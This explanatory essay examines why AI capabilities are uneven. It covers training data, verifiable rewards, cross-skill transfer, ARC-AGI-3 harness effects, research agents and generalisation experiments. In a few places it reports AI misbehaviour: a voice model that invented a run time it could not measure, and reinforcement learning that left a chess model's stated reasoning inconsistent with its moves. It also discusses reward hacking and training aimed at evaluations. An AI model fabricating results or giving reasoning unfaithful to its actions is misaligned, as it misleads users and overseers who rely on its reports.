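Andrej Karpathy has given chess as an example of a skill that depended on what a developer happened to include in the training data. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and according to third-party notes on a talk he gave, Karpathy said this was largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data. Many people attribute the improvement to the model's size instead. A summary reposted by MarketNews gives the extra data only as a possible cause.

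OpenAI has confirmed part of Karpathy's account. In a December 2023 paper quoted by Willison (2024), it reported that the chess games in GPT-4's pre-training data were filtered to include only those by players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. But this doesn't establish how much chess was in GPT-3.5's training data, or how well GPT-4 would have played without the games, so his account remains plausible but unproven.

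### Skills that a program can check

Reinforcement learning depends on whether a computer can check that the model has succeeded. Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that this drives the jagged frontier. In his account, programmers could once automate only what they could specify step by step, but by letting a model practise, they can now automate whatever they can verify. For this to work, the model must be able to start again and make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process must be able to reward each attempt.

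Maths and code meet all three, but writing a novel doesn't, because no program can reliably judge whether a novel is good. Skills like this have to improve through weaker methods, such as imitation, or through what Karpathy calls "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed". In summer 2025 there were rumours that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would extend reinforcement learning to every field, but The Decoder reported in April 2026 that nothing concrete had appeared.

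The argument that training strengthens skills whose answers can be checked automatically explains models' strength in maths and code well, but it doesn't easily explain their weakness at reading clocks. A short program can draw a clock showing any chosen time, so it can produce millions of examples with known answers. Yet the best model scored only 13.3% on ClockBench at its launch. Letter counts are even easier to check, but models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" for years.

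A lack of successful attempts to reward is unlikely to be the main reason models struggle to read clocks. If every attempt failed, training would have no success to strengthen. But if a model read each clock correctly 13.3% of the time, and the attempts were independent, eight attempts at the same clock would include at least one success 68% of the time.

A simpler explanation is that nobody had trained the models much on clocks. The summary from MarketNews adds this to Karpathy's argument, with a rough formula:

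capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

If the factors multiply, a skill can stay weak when any one of them is close to zero, even if the skill is easy to check. Code scores high on all four, whereas few customers would pay extra for a chatbot that can read a clock. The formula fits the evidence better, but it is also harder to prove wrong, because outsiders can't observe training attention and could always explain a weak skill by supposing that it had received too little. Developers could test the formula by recording how much they trained each skill before measuring how well the model performs it.

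The two stages of training also depend on each other. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains*, trained language models on chess, where a computer can check every move. Reinforcement learning worked best after they had trained the model to predict the best move directly. But reinforcement learning also made the model's written reasoning inconsistent with the moves it chose, so this kind of training can improve a model's results without improving its explanations.

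### Sutskever's two explanations

Ilya Sutskever offered Patel two explanations for why models do so well on difficult tests but then bring back a bug they have just fixed. The first, which he called the more "whimsical", is that reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, so that they become unaware of some basic things even as they become more aware of others.

Sutskever's second explanation is that developers choose what a model practises and want it to do well on public evaluations at release, so they may build training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises) that resemble those evaluations. He thinks this happens inadvertently. Patel joked that the human researchers are doing the real "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

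Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

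Some public evidence supports the second explanation, but it is indirect. Sutskever said he had only heard that every company has teams producing new environments. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that teaching a model to use a web browser may require developers to build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Microsoft AI (2026) calls its development process "a hill-climbing machine" and cites scores in competition maths and coding to show the strength of the first model from that process. None of this proves that any company copied its environments from the evaluations.

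The second explanation also depends on how widely skills transfer. If practice at competition problems improved every kind of programming, it wouldn't matter much that developers chose those problems because of a test. Sutskever acknowledged this, saying the choice of environments could explain a lot if models also generalise poorly.

### Does practice at maths help with anything else?

If reinforcement learning narrows models, as Sutskever's first explanation suggests, a model trained only on maths should get worse at other things. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pre-trained. They trained one copy on 5,000 maths problems, rewarding correct answers. They trained another on 5,000 open-ended chat requests, using a reward model (a separate model trained on people's preferences) to score its replies.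 The table shows some of the results in per cent.

| | Before | Trained on maths | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on maths greatly improved code, although the maths problems contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but only about half as much as training on chat did. More surprisingly, training on chat improved maths and code almost as much as training on maths did, even though nothing checked the answers. A verifiable skill can therefore improve without verifiable rewards, at least in a model this small.

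The model may have already learned much of its maths and code ability in pre-training and needed only a little more training to use these skills. Most of the gains in both areas appeared with 1,000 training prompts, which fits that idea.

Some of the improvement could also come from learning how to present an answer. Yin and colleagues checked this on maths problems. The original model lost only 1.8% of the problems to badly formatted answers, while the share it lost to reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after training on maths. The much larger gain in code is harder to interpret because this check covered maths.

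*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows that answer format can have a large effect on test scores. Researchers trained a model to find counterexamples, cases that prove a mathematical claim false, and then tested it on ordinary maths problems. The original model scored 13%, largely because it didn't follow the required answer format. Training it to imitate examples raised this to 55%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65%. Only the ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is good evidence that practice with counterexamples improved other maths.

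Yin and colleagues trained a third copy of the model on questions from many subjects, and its GPQA score fell from 43.4% to 38.9%. That is nine fewer correct answers on the 198-question version of GPQA they used, so the drop could be due to chance.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found larger losses when they changed the training method. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems, one by reinforcement learning with only the final answers and the other by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions. These were correct solutions from a larger model.

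| | Before | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies became much better at maths and planning. But the one that imitated solutions lost over a third of its score for following instructions and nearly all of its score for spotting false statements, while the other lost nothing on these tests. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models that were strong at maths. In most of them, the gains had not carried over to other fields, and training method was a better predictor of whether they had than model size or design.

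They measure transfer with an index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere / average relative gain in maths)

For the copy trained with reinforcement learning, the index was 29.3 on four tests that need little reasoning. About 88% of that came from a test of answering questions in conversation, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without that test, the index would be below 5. Practice at maths had little effect, good or bad, on most skills of this kind.

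Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how much each one changes the model. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards another model's wording, including details irrelevant to solving the problem, while reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat its own successful attempts. The output probabilities did change less with reinforcement learning. The researchers' measure of internal change supports the explanation less well, because on tests that need little reasoning it was 38.2 for the copy trained with supervised fine-tuning and 36.9 for the one trained with reinforcement learning, although the two copies' average scores were 21.1% and 53.2%.

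These experiments count against the idea that reinforcement learning always narrows a model. They can't rule out narrowing in leading models, because both used small models and short training runs. Sutskever mentioned reports that companies now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, and narrowing might appear only after training on that scale.

### Training as a limited budget

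Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to turn these ideas into a general theory. Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction that most quickly reduces its errors on the training data. The same step also changes each of the model's capabilities, some much more than others. If a step changes m capabilities by the amounts a₁ to a_m, ignoring signs, then the share of "optimisation energy" that goes to capability i is

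E_i = a_i / (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_m)

If one training step changes maths by 8 units, code by 1 and clock reading by 1, their shares of the total change are 80%, 10% and 10%. Shu and Wei define jaggedness as the variance of the capabilities' total gains over a training run. This measure compares the model with an earlier version of itself, while the index from Morris and colleagues compares it with people.

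The theory assumes that capabilities change smoothly as the parameters change and that no step makes any of the capabilities worse, at least to a first approximation. It also assumes that the gain in each capability is between α and β times the energy it receives, where α and β are constants. Shu and Wei conclude that concentrating energy on a few capabilities produces jaggedness, and that with a fixed budget, more energy for one leaves less for the rest.

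The second assumption rules out losses like the decline in instruction-following that Huan and colleagues observed. Shu and Wei discuss such losses separately, using what they call coupling. Two capabilities are positively coupled if the parameter changes that improve one also tend to improve the other, and negatively coupled if those changes tend to make the other worse. This is probably the most useful part of the theory, because it allows for training on maths to help code while harming something else.

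Their main result also doesn't follow from the assumptions. Suppose maths receives one unit of energy and gains 2 points from it, while code receives two units and gains 1 point from each. This satisfies the assumptions if α is 1 and β is 2. The energy is split unevenly, but both capabilities gain 2 points, so there is no jaggedness. The result would hold if every unit of energy produced the same gain, but then it would be close to true by definition.

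The budget claim is also weaker than it sounds. Giving maths more energy lowers the minimum gain the theory guarantees for the other capabilities, but it does not necessarily lower their actual gains. The shares also depend on how a tester scores each capability. Marking maths out of 100 instead of 1 would multiply its a_i by 100 without changing the model. Shu and Wei acknowledge that there is no single correct way to define the capabilities.

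The paper does not test the theory on large models. It contains no experiments, only a worked example with two capabilities in a simple linear model. It does make testable predictions, including that concentrated energy early in training should predict later jaggedness better than parameter count does.

A comparison by Yin and colleagues gives a rough idea of whether the budget matters in practice. When they replaced half of the maths problems with chat requests and used the same reward model for both, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.3% to 54.0%, while the maths score barely changed, from 78.8% to 78.6%. A strict trade-off would have lowered the maths score. But the model made most of its gain in maths with only about 1,000 prompts, so the remaining 2,500 problems may have been more than enough, and a trade-off could still appear when training is scarce.

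### What happens when developers repair one weak skill?

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when a developer adds data or training environments for something a model does badly.

| Explanation | The skill itself | Related skills |
|---|---|---|
| It was rare in the training text | Improves | Change little, unless the model is large or reasons at length |
| No program could check it, or nobody trained it | Improves once the model can practise | May improve, but the argument doesn't predict how much |
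| Reinforcement learning narrows the model | Improves | May get worse |
| Developers train for evaluations | Improves less than the test score | Change little |
| Training has a limited budget | Improves | Improve if positively coupled, get worse if negatively coupled |

The first row describes GPT-4's performance on ciphers well. GPT-4 had learned shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2, so examples of a shift of 2 might have taught it only that shift. o1-preview performed much more similarly on common and rare versions of a task, which suggests that it had learned something more general.

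The results from small models suggest that training on one skill can also improve closely related skills. In both experiments that used reinforcement learning, training on maths improved coding. Coupling between skills could explain this, as well as the smaller gains in conversation. But the theory allows for both gains and losses, so it can't predict either without a way to measure coupling in advance.

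The improvement in reading clocks seems more like a narrow repair, since the gains from the further training that Fu and colleagues studied carried over only partly to clocks that looked different. The fix for counting the r's in "strawberry" may be narrower still, because adding another r to the word sometimes brought the mistake back.

A developer could test these explanations by training a model to read clocks and then testing it on unfamiliar clocks, pressure gauges and compasses. If the model improved only on familiar clocks, it would have learned little about reading a pointer's angle. If it also improved on gauges, training in one environment would have improved several skills. Patel told Sutskever that developers could either keep adding environments or find a way for models to learn more from each one. For now, Ng expects developers to keep fixing weak skills one at a time.

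## Are the gaps closing?

If developers fix weak skills one at a time, as Ng expects, models will improve at them but may not become less uneven. Suppose a model's z-scores, which compare it with people, are 2 in maths and −2 in reading clocks. If both rise by 1, the model reads clocks much better, but the two scores are still 4 apart and its jaggedness index J is still 2. J falls only if clock reading improves faster than maths. Even then, a better model may attempt work its predecessors couldn't, such as a week-long project, and be bad at some part of it.

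Many weak skills clearly improved in 2026. It is harder to show that they are catching up with the strong ones, and new gaps have appeared.

### Progress on elementary questions

Google reported "significant progress" on Humanity's First Exam in the six months before launch but gave no figures. The choice of questions could also exaggerate that progress, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which their panel of older models had made an error. Suppose an older and a newer model each fail 5% of a large set of questions, and their failures are independent. If a tester keeps only the questions the older model failed, that model will score 0% on them and the newer one about 95%, although neither is better. The effect on the real exam must be much weaker, since a single error from the panel was enough to keep a question. A fair measure of progress needs questions chosen without looking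 at either model's answers.

Pictures caused most of the errors that remained in November. Their share of errors would grow even if models were improving at both pictures and text, as long as they were improving faster at text, so this doesn't mean that models are getting worse at pictures.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September

The best-documented improvement in a weak skill is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. About 500 members of the public played the games before launch, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so it earns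 less for completing a level inefficiently.

The early scores in the table come from Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026) and from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The July scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
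| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

All six models used the same kind of minimal harness, which ARC Prize applies to every company's models. Around the time of the Opus 4.8 result, ARC Prize slightly reworded the default prompt to invite models to pass notes from one action to the next. This change may have contributed to the later scores.

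The rise was steep partly because leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. ARC Prize, which found this, had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they solved. A model that narrowly fails to understand most games will therefore score close to zero, and a moderate improvement in understanding can raise its score a great deal.

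On ARC Prize's three benchmarks, the gap between the weakest skill and the others narrowed between GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. The score on ARC-AGI-3, the weakest of the three, rose by about 55 points, while the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 97.5% to 98.5% and on ARC-AGI-2 from 92.5% to 95.0%. But GPT-5.6 was already so close to the maximum on the two older benchmarks that GPT-6 had little room to improve. Once the strong skills are near the top of the scale, any large gain in a weak one narrows the gap in percentages, even if the underlying abilities continue to move apart.

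### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

On the day ARC Prize published Astra's 62.7%, it also published a score of 99.9% for the same model in a different harness.

OpenAI had complained about the original harness in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, so the company was puzzled that it scored only 7.8% on much simpler games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders trace part of the problem to the harness's limits on the model's memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

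They changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard method without company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair.

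By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both kinds of harness. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. Its Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and summaries. Astra's score depended much more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
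|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A player can do badly at these games by failing to work out the rules or by losing track of them later. The Provider Adapter makes it much easier to keep track of the rules, and with it Astra solved almost everything. Its lower scores in the Standard harness therefore come mostly from having to preserve what it had learned in its own notes. It took fairly good notes, inventing a compact shorthand such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", but it evidently left out things it needed.

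Lost memory explains only part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Sol reached just 38.3% even when it kept its reasoning, so its main weakness seems to have been something else. Most of the difference between Sol and Astra remains when both use the same harness. A widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses, and TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

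Astra's higher score is closer to what a user would experience, since OpenAI's own products use both memory settings, and people who play the games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future system as capable as people should be able to solve the games under that harness.

ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. If that is right, Sol with its reasoning retained scored not far below the average tester. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring method does make a perfect score difficult for anyone.

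A missing tool can also look like a missing skill. R&D World describes a video in which someone asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it seconds later and received a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. Adding one should fix the timing, but the model may still invent an answer when it lacks some other tool.

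### Since October

Models from several companies now score above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* confirms that listed scores can come from either harness. These scores therefore can't simply be added to the series that ended at 62.7%.

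Many other new models still score near zero. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. The gap has closed for the strongest models, but people using cheaper or open models may notice little improvement.

Models and people also still differ in cost. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the run that scored 99.9%. If the run covered 55 hidden games, the number ARC Prize gave when it tested Opus 4.8, each game cost about $342. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

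ARC Prize does not claim that Astra matches human ability in general. The ARC Prize games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much real work has neither.

### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

Scientific research is less tidy, and models' results there have been more mixed. According to R&D World's coverage of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, leading models beat human chemists on average on a chemistry benchmark but scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, another research benchmark, the best system scored 38.8% and experts with PhDs scored 83.5%, though the systems tested are probably out of date.

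In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables has changed in character. Each agent worked on one question and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, graphics processors for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

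The agents did the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, one agent found the cause and fixed it. The only technical fault that needed human help was a bug in the harness. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

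The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

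The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. They mainly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the research, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviewer may not have had good judgement either, because one that rejected every paper would also have been right about these two.

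Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and found nearly all the same problems, so the problems weren't specific to one model or harness.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work, which could have made them harsher. No human team tried the same questions in six days, and the original authors had spent months on them. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are well below borderline. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

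Most people couldn't write a good conference paper, so failing to write one is different from miscounting coffee mugs. The result is jagged because the system could run hundreds of experiments unaided but took a few failed attempts as proof that something was impossible, a mistake that a researcher with that ability wouldn't normally make.

This gap may not be new. An agent that gets stuck installing software never has to decide whether its evidence is good enough. As agents get better at engineering, they reach later stages of the work, which expose weaknesses they probably already had.

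### Has the model learned the skill or the question?

A model that starts passing a test it used to fail may have learned the skill, or it may have learned only the questions used to test it. The simplest check is to write new variants of the questions after the model's release, so it can't have trained on them. An older model should be tested on the same variants to make sure they are as difficult as the originals.

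| | Known questions | New variants |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 20% |
| New model after a patch | 95% | 25% |
| New model after a general repair | 95% | 93% |

A tester can then calculate how much of the improvement carried over:

share carried over = gain on new variants / gain on known questions

This is 5/75 (7%) for the patch and 73/75 (97%) for the general repair. Adding an extra r to "strawberry" was an informal version of this test, but it didn't include the older model for comparison.

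That comparison matters because new questions can be harder than old ones. In ARC Prize's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. Familiarity with the public games or a difference in difficulty could explain the gap, and the two scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

Variants of a known question only test whether a model can handle small changes to it. A stricter test holds back whole families of questions, so the developer hasn't seen any of that type. The private prompts in Humanity's First Exam could serve this purpose. If later models improve much more on the public prompts than on the private ones, developers have probably trained on the public ones. ARC Prize takes a similar precaution by reporting the best scores only on tasks it doesn't publish (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

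Hidden questions prevent a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still train it on similar material. ARC Prize has published 25 games that anyone can play, and a developer could build hundreds more like them. There is no evidence here that OpenAI did this for Astra, but a high score on the hidden games doesn't rule it out.

The most demanding test is therefore of a related skill that nobody trained. ARC Prize's successive benchmarks come close to such a test for models that did well on the earlier ones. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses games, Inkling scores 2.55% and Sonnet 72.44%. Different harnesses may explain part of that gap, but Inkling's skill at the older puzzles clearly didn't carry over to the games.

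Astra's skill at the games doesn't require it to be good at interpreting images. According to OpenAI, the benchmark sends each frame to the model as text. Astra still failed almost half of the visual tasks in Humanity's Sixth Sense.

### Famous failures and newly discovered ones

People's impressions of progress also depend on which failures they hear about. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 everyday questions wrong, and 20 of those mistakes become famous. If the developer fixes only those 20, anyone who retries the famous questions will get correct answers, but the overall failure rate will have fallen only from 10% to 8%.

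New tests create the opposite impression. Suppose the original model got 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong and a later model gets only 10 wrong. If testers built a new exam from each model's failures, both models would score 0% on their own exams, even though the failure rate had fallen by 90%.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam partly by selecting questions that models couldn't yet answer. ARC Prize describes its series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and people, and makes a new version as models master the last. These are sensible ways to find weaknesses, but each new test begins with low scores because it was designed around them.

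A tester could measure the trend by drawing a random sample of the questions people ask, without first checking which ones models fail, and keeping it private. Running every new model on the same sample would show how fast the failure rate was falling and whether any model failed questions that its predecessor got right.

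## Do the failures show a deeper limit in how models generalise?

A random sample of everyday questions would show how fast models were improving, but not whether their remaining mistakes had a common cause. Some researchers think the mistakes arise because models apply what they have learned to too narrow a range of cases, and that fixing individual mistakes leaves this problem in place. Others think the mistakes have many separate causes, which better data, training and tools will gradually remove.

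### What the two sides claim

Ilya Sutskever claims that models generalise much worse than people. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel split this into two claims, that models need far more examples than people do and that they are harder to teach even with plenty of examples. A junior researcher can pick up a way of working by talking to a mentor and reading the mentor's code, whereas a model needs a purpose-built series of tasks and rewards.

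Sutskever's explanation is that people are better at learning than models. He said that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data used in pre-training and knows much less than a model, but knows those things more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes models make.

People may learn to see and move quickly because hundreds of millions of years of evolution prepared their brains for it. Sutskever thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, so a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours already has that ability. But maths and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better general method of learning than models do, not just better built-in knowledge.

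The argument is suggestive but incomplete. Maths may draw on much older abilities that evolution could have prepared people for, such as planning, using language and keeping track of objects. Schools have also had centuries to work out how to teach maths to people.

Sutskever's analogy of the two programming students leaves a similar question open, because it doesn't explain why the students differ. When Patel asked what the student who practised for only 100 hours had been doing beforehand, Sutskever replied that such people have "it", a quality he had seen in a fellow undergraduate.

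He doesn't think the difference is permanent. He sees people as proof that a machine could learn this way too. He accepts, though, that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make it harder. He said he had opinions about the missing principle but couldn't discuss them.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in a June 2026 essay for The Yale Review that jaggedness "arguably results from the intrinsic limitations of LLMs". She contrasts people, who are curious, have bodies, act on the world and care about the consequences, with language models, which learn by passively predicting text. She also quotes a stronger claim from 2022 by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning. They wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained.

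These differences are real, but the essay doesn't establish that they cause the failures. Counting the letters in a word, for example, doesn't seem to require a body. Developers also no longer train leading models on language alone. They also use images and tasks that the models have to carry out.

Mitchell's later comments focus more on measurement. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argued in August that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. If she is right, it is harder to tell whether a failure comes from an intrinsic limit, because a poor test can exaggerate weaknesses as well as strengths.

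Andrej Karpathy took the opposite view in his 2024 post on jagged intelligence, writing that he didn't think these problems were fundamental. He later argued that models are strong at tasks with verifiable results because developers can train them on those tasks, but this gives little assurance about skills that can't be trained this way.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Models trained with today's methods could generalise worse than people even if most of the famous failures have simpler causes and none is permanent.

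### People and models learning the same task

Sutskever's claim compares models with people, so the best evidence would come from having both learn the same new thing from the same examples. Han and McClelland did this in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, using a simple task with unfamiliar inputs. People learned the task and reliably applied it to new cases, while language models fine-tuned on the same inputs largely failed to apply what they had learned, and their prior expectations influenced them more than people's did. The people who did best had actively formed an efficient way to represent the material, which helped them learn it and apply it to new cases.

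This supports Sutskever, but only for fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters to fit the examples. A user would more often put the examples in the prompt, where the model could reason about them before answering, and the result might differ.

People also keep learning while they work on a single problem. Steve Newman, a software engineer quoted by Understanding AI, says that working on a problem taught him more about it and forced him to keep changing his plan. A model that reasons at length can change its plan too. But in ordinary use its parameters stay the same, so it starts the next problem knowing no more than before unless its harness has saved notes.

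### A puzzle solver that fails on nearly solved puzzles

This question is hard to study in large models because outsiders rarely know what the models were trained on. Several researchers have therefore trained small networks on problems whose rules they know exactly.

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a model with the same kind of architecture as ChatGPT on solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The solutions came from a program that solved a million randomly scrambled boards. Bhatia wrote each game as a string of tokens and trained the model to predict the next token. The first 16 tokens gave the starting board, each later one named the tile to slide into the empty square, and a full stop marked the end.

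The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests, it made exactly the same moves as the program would have. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the training data included about 0.00001% of them.

Bhatia next gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. When he gave it a board that was already solved, it started moving tiles instead of stopping. The model had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so the errors didn't show up as low confidence.

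Random scrambling almost never produces an easy board. Only about one arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so there is about a 72% chance that the million random boards in the training data included no starting board this easy. The 3,000 test boards were scrambled the same way, and the chance that they included even one was about 0.1%. The model's 99.9% score therefore gave almost no information about easy boards.

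But the model had seen nearly solved boards in training. Every solution passes through one just before it ends, so the data included a million of them, each followed by the right move and a full stop. The model could finish from such a position when its own moves had led there, but not when the same position was the starting board. Someone who understood the puzzle would see no difference between the two cases, but the model had learned only how to continue solutions to scrambled boards.

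This is a clear failure to generalise, but it doesn't show how hard the problem would be to fix. A researcher could add boards that start one to ten moves from the solution to the training data, then test the model on boards 11 to 20 moves away. If the model solved those too, it had only needed slightly more varied training data. If it solved only boards at the distances in the new data, the problem would look more serious.

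### Mistakes near a boundary

Missing examples seem to explain much of the puzzle model's failure, and Gans's model of jaggedness is also based on gaps in knowledge. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, a preprint by Ioannis Tsiokos, provides evidence that such gaps aren't the only cause.

In his artificial task, a board consists of four numbers, each placed in one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters. The board is low if that total is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral otherwise. A high board switches a hidden setting on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The setting determines the probabilities that the next board will be low, neutral or high, and the network has to predict those probabilities.

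Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible combinations of totals. Three networks misclassified 58, 328 and 87 of them, or at most 1.3%. Of these 473 mistakes, 433 (92%) were on boards with a slot-1 total from 11 to 13 or from 23 to 25, right beside the cut-offs. Those boards make up 3.8% of all boards.

Adding more training examples at the cut-offs didn't reliably help. Tsiokos reduced errors more by keeping the data the same and changing how information reached the prediction. Networks that had also learned to output the totals, but didn't use that output in their predictions, misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. When he connected the output to the prediction, the errors fell to 117, 43 and 39.

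The form of the information mattered too. He supplied some networks with correct totals, either as a row of switches with one for each possible total or as fractions. Three networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when given switches, and 317, 121 and 10 when given fractions.

A network could also lose what it had learned. Tsiokos took a network that computed the totals perfectly and trained it further, correcting only its final predictions. After one update, it was right on only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences in three runs.

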